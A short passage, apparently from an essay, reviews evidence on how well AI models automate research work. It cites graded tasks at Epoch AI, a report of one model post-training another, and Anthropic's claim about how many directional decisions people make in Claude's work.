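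Other evidence is more favorable. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. AI had failed every task in a colleague's earlier, smaller trial. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the final stage of another model's training from a fairly vague instruction. It also reports Anthropic's statement that, in the work Claude handles between major breakthroughs, people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That figure describes how much Anthropic already defers to Claude, not how many of Claude's decisions were good.
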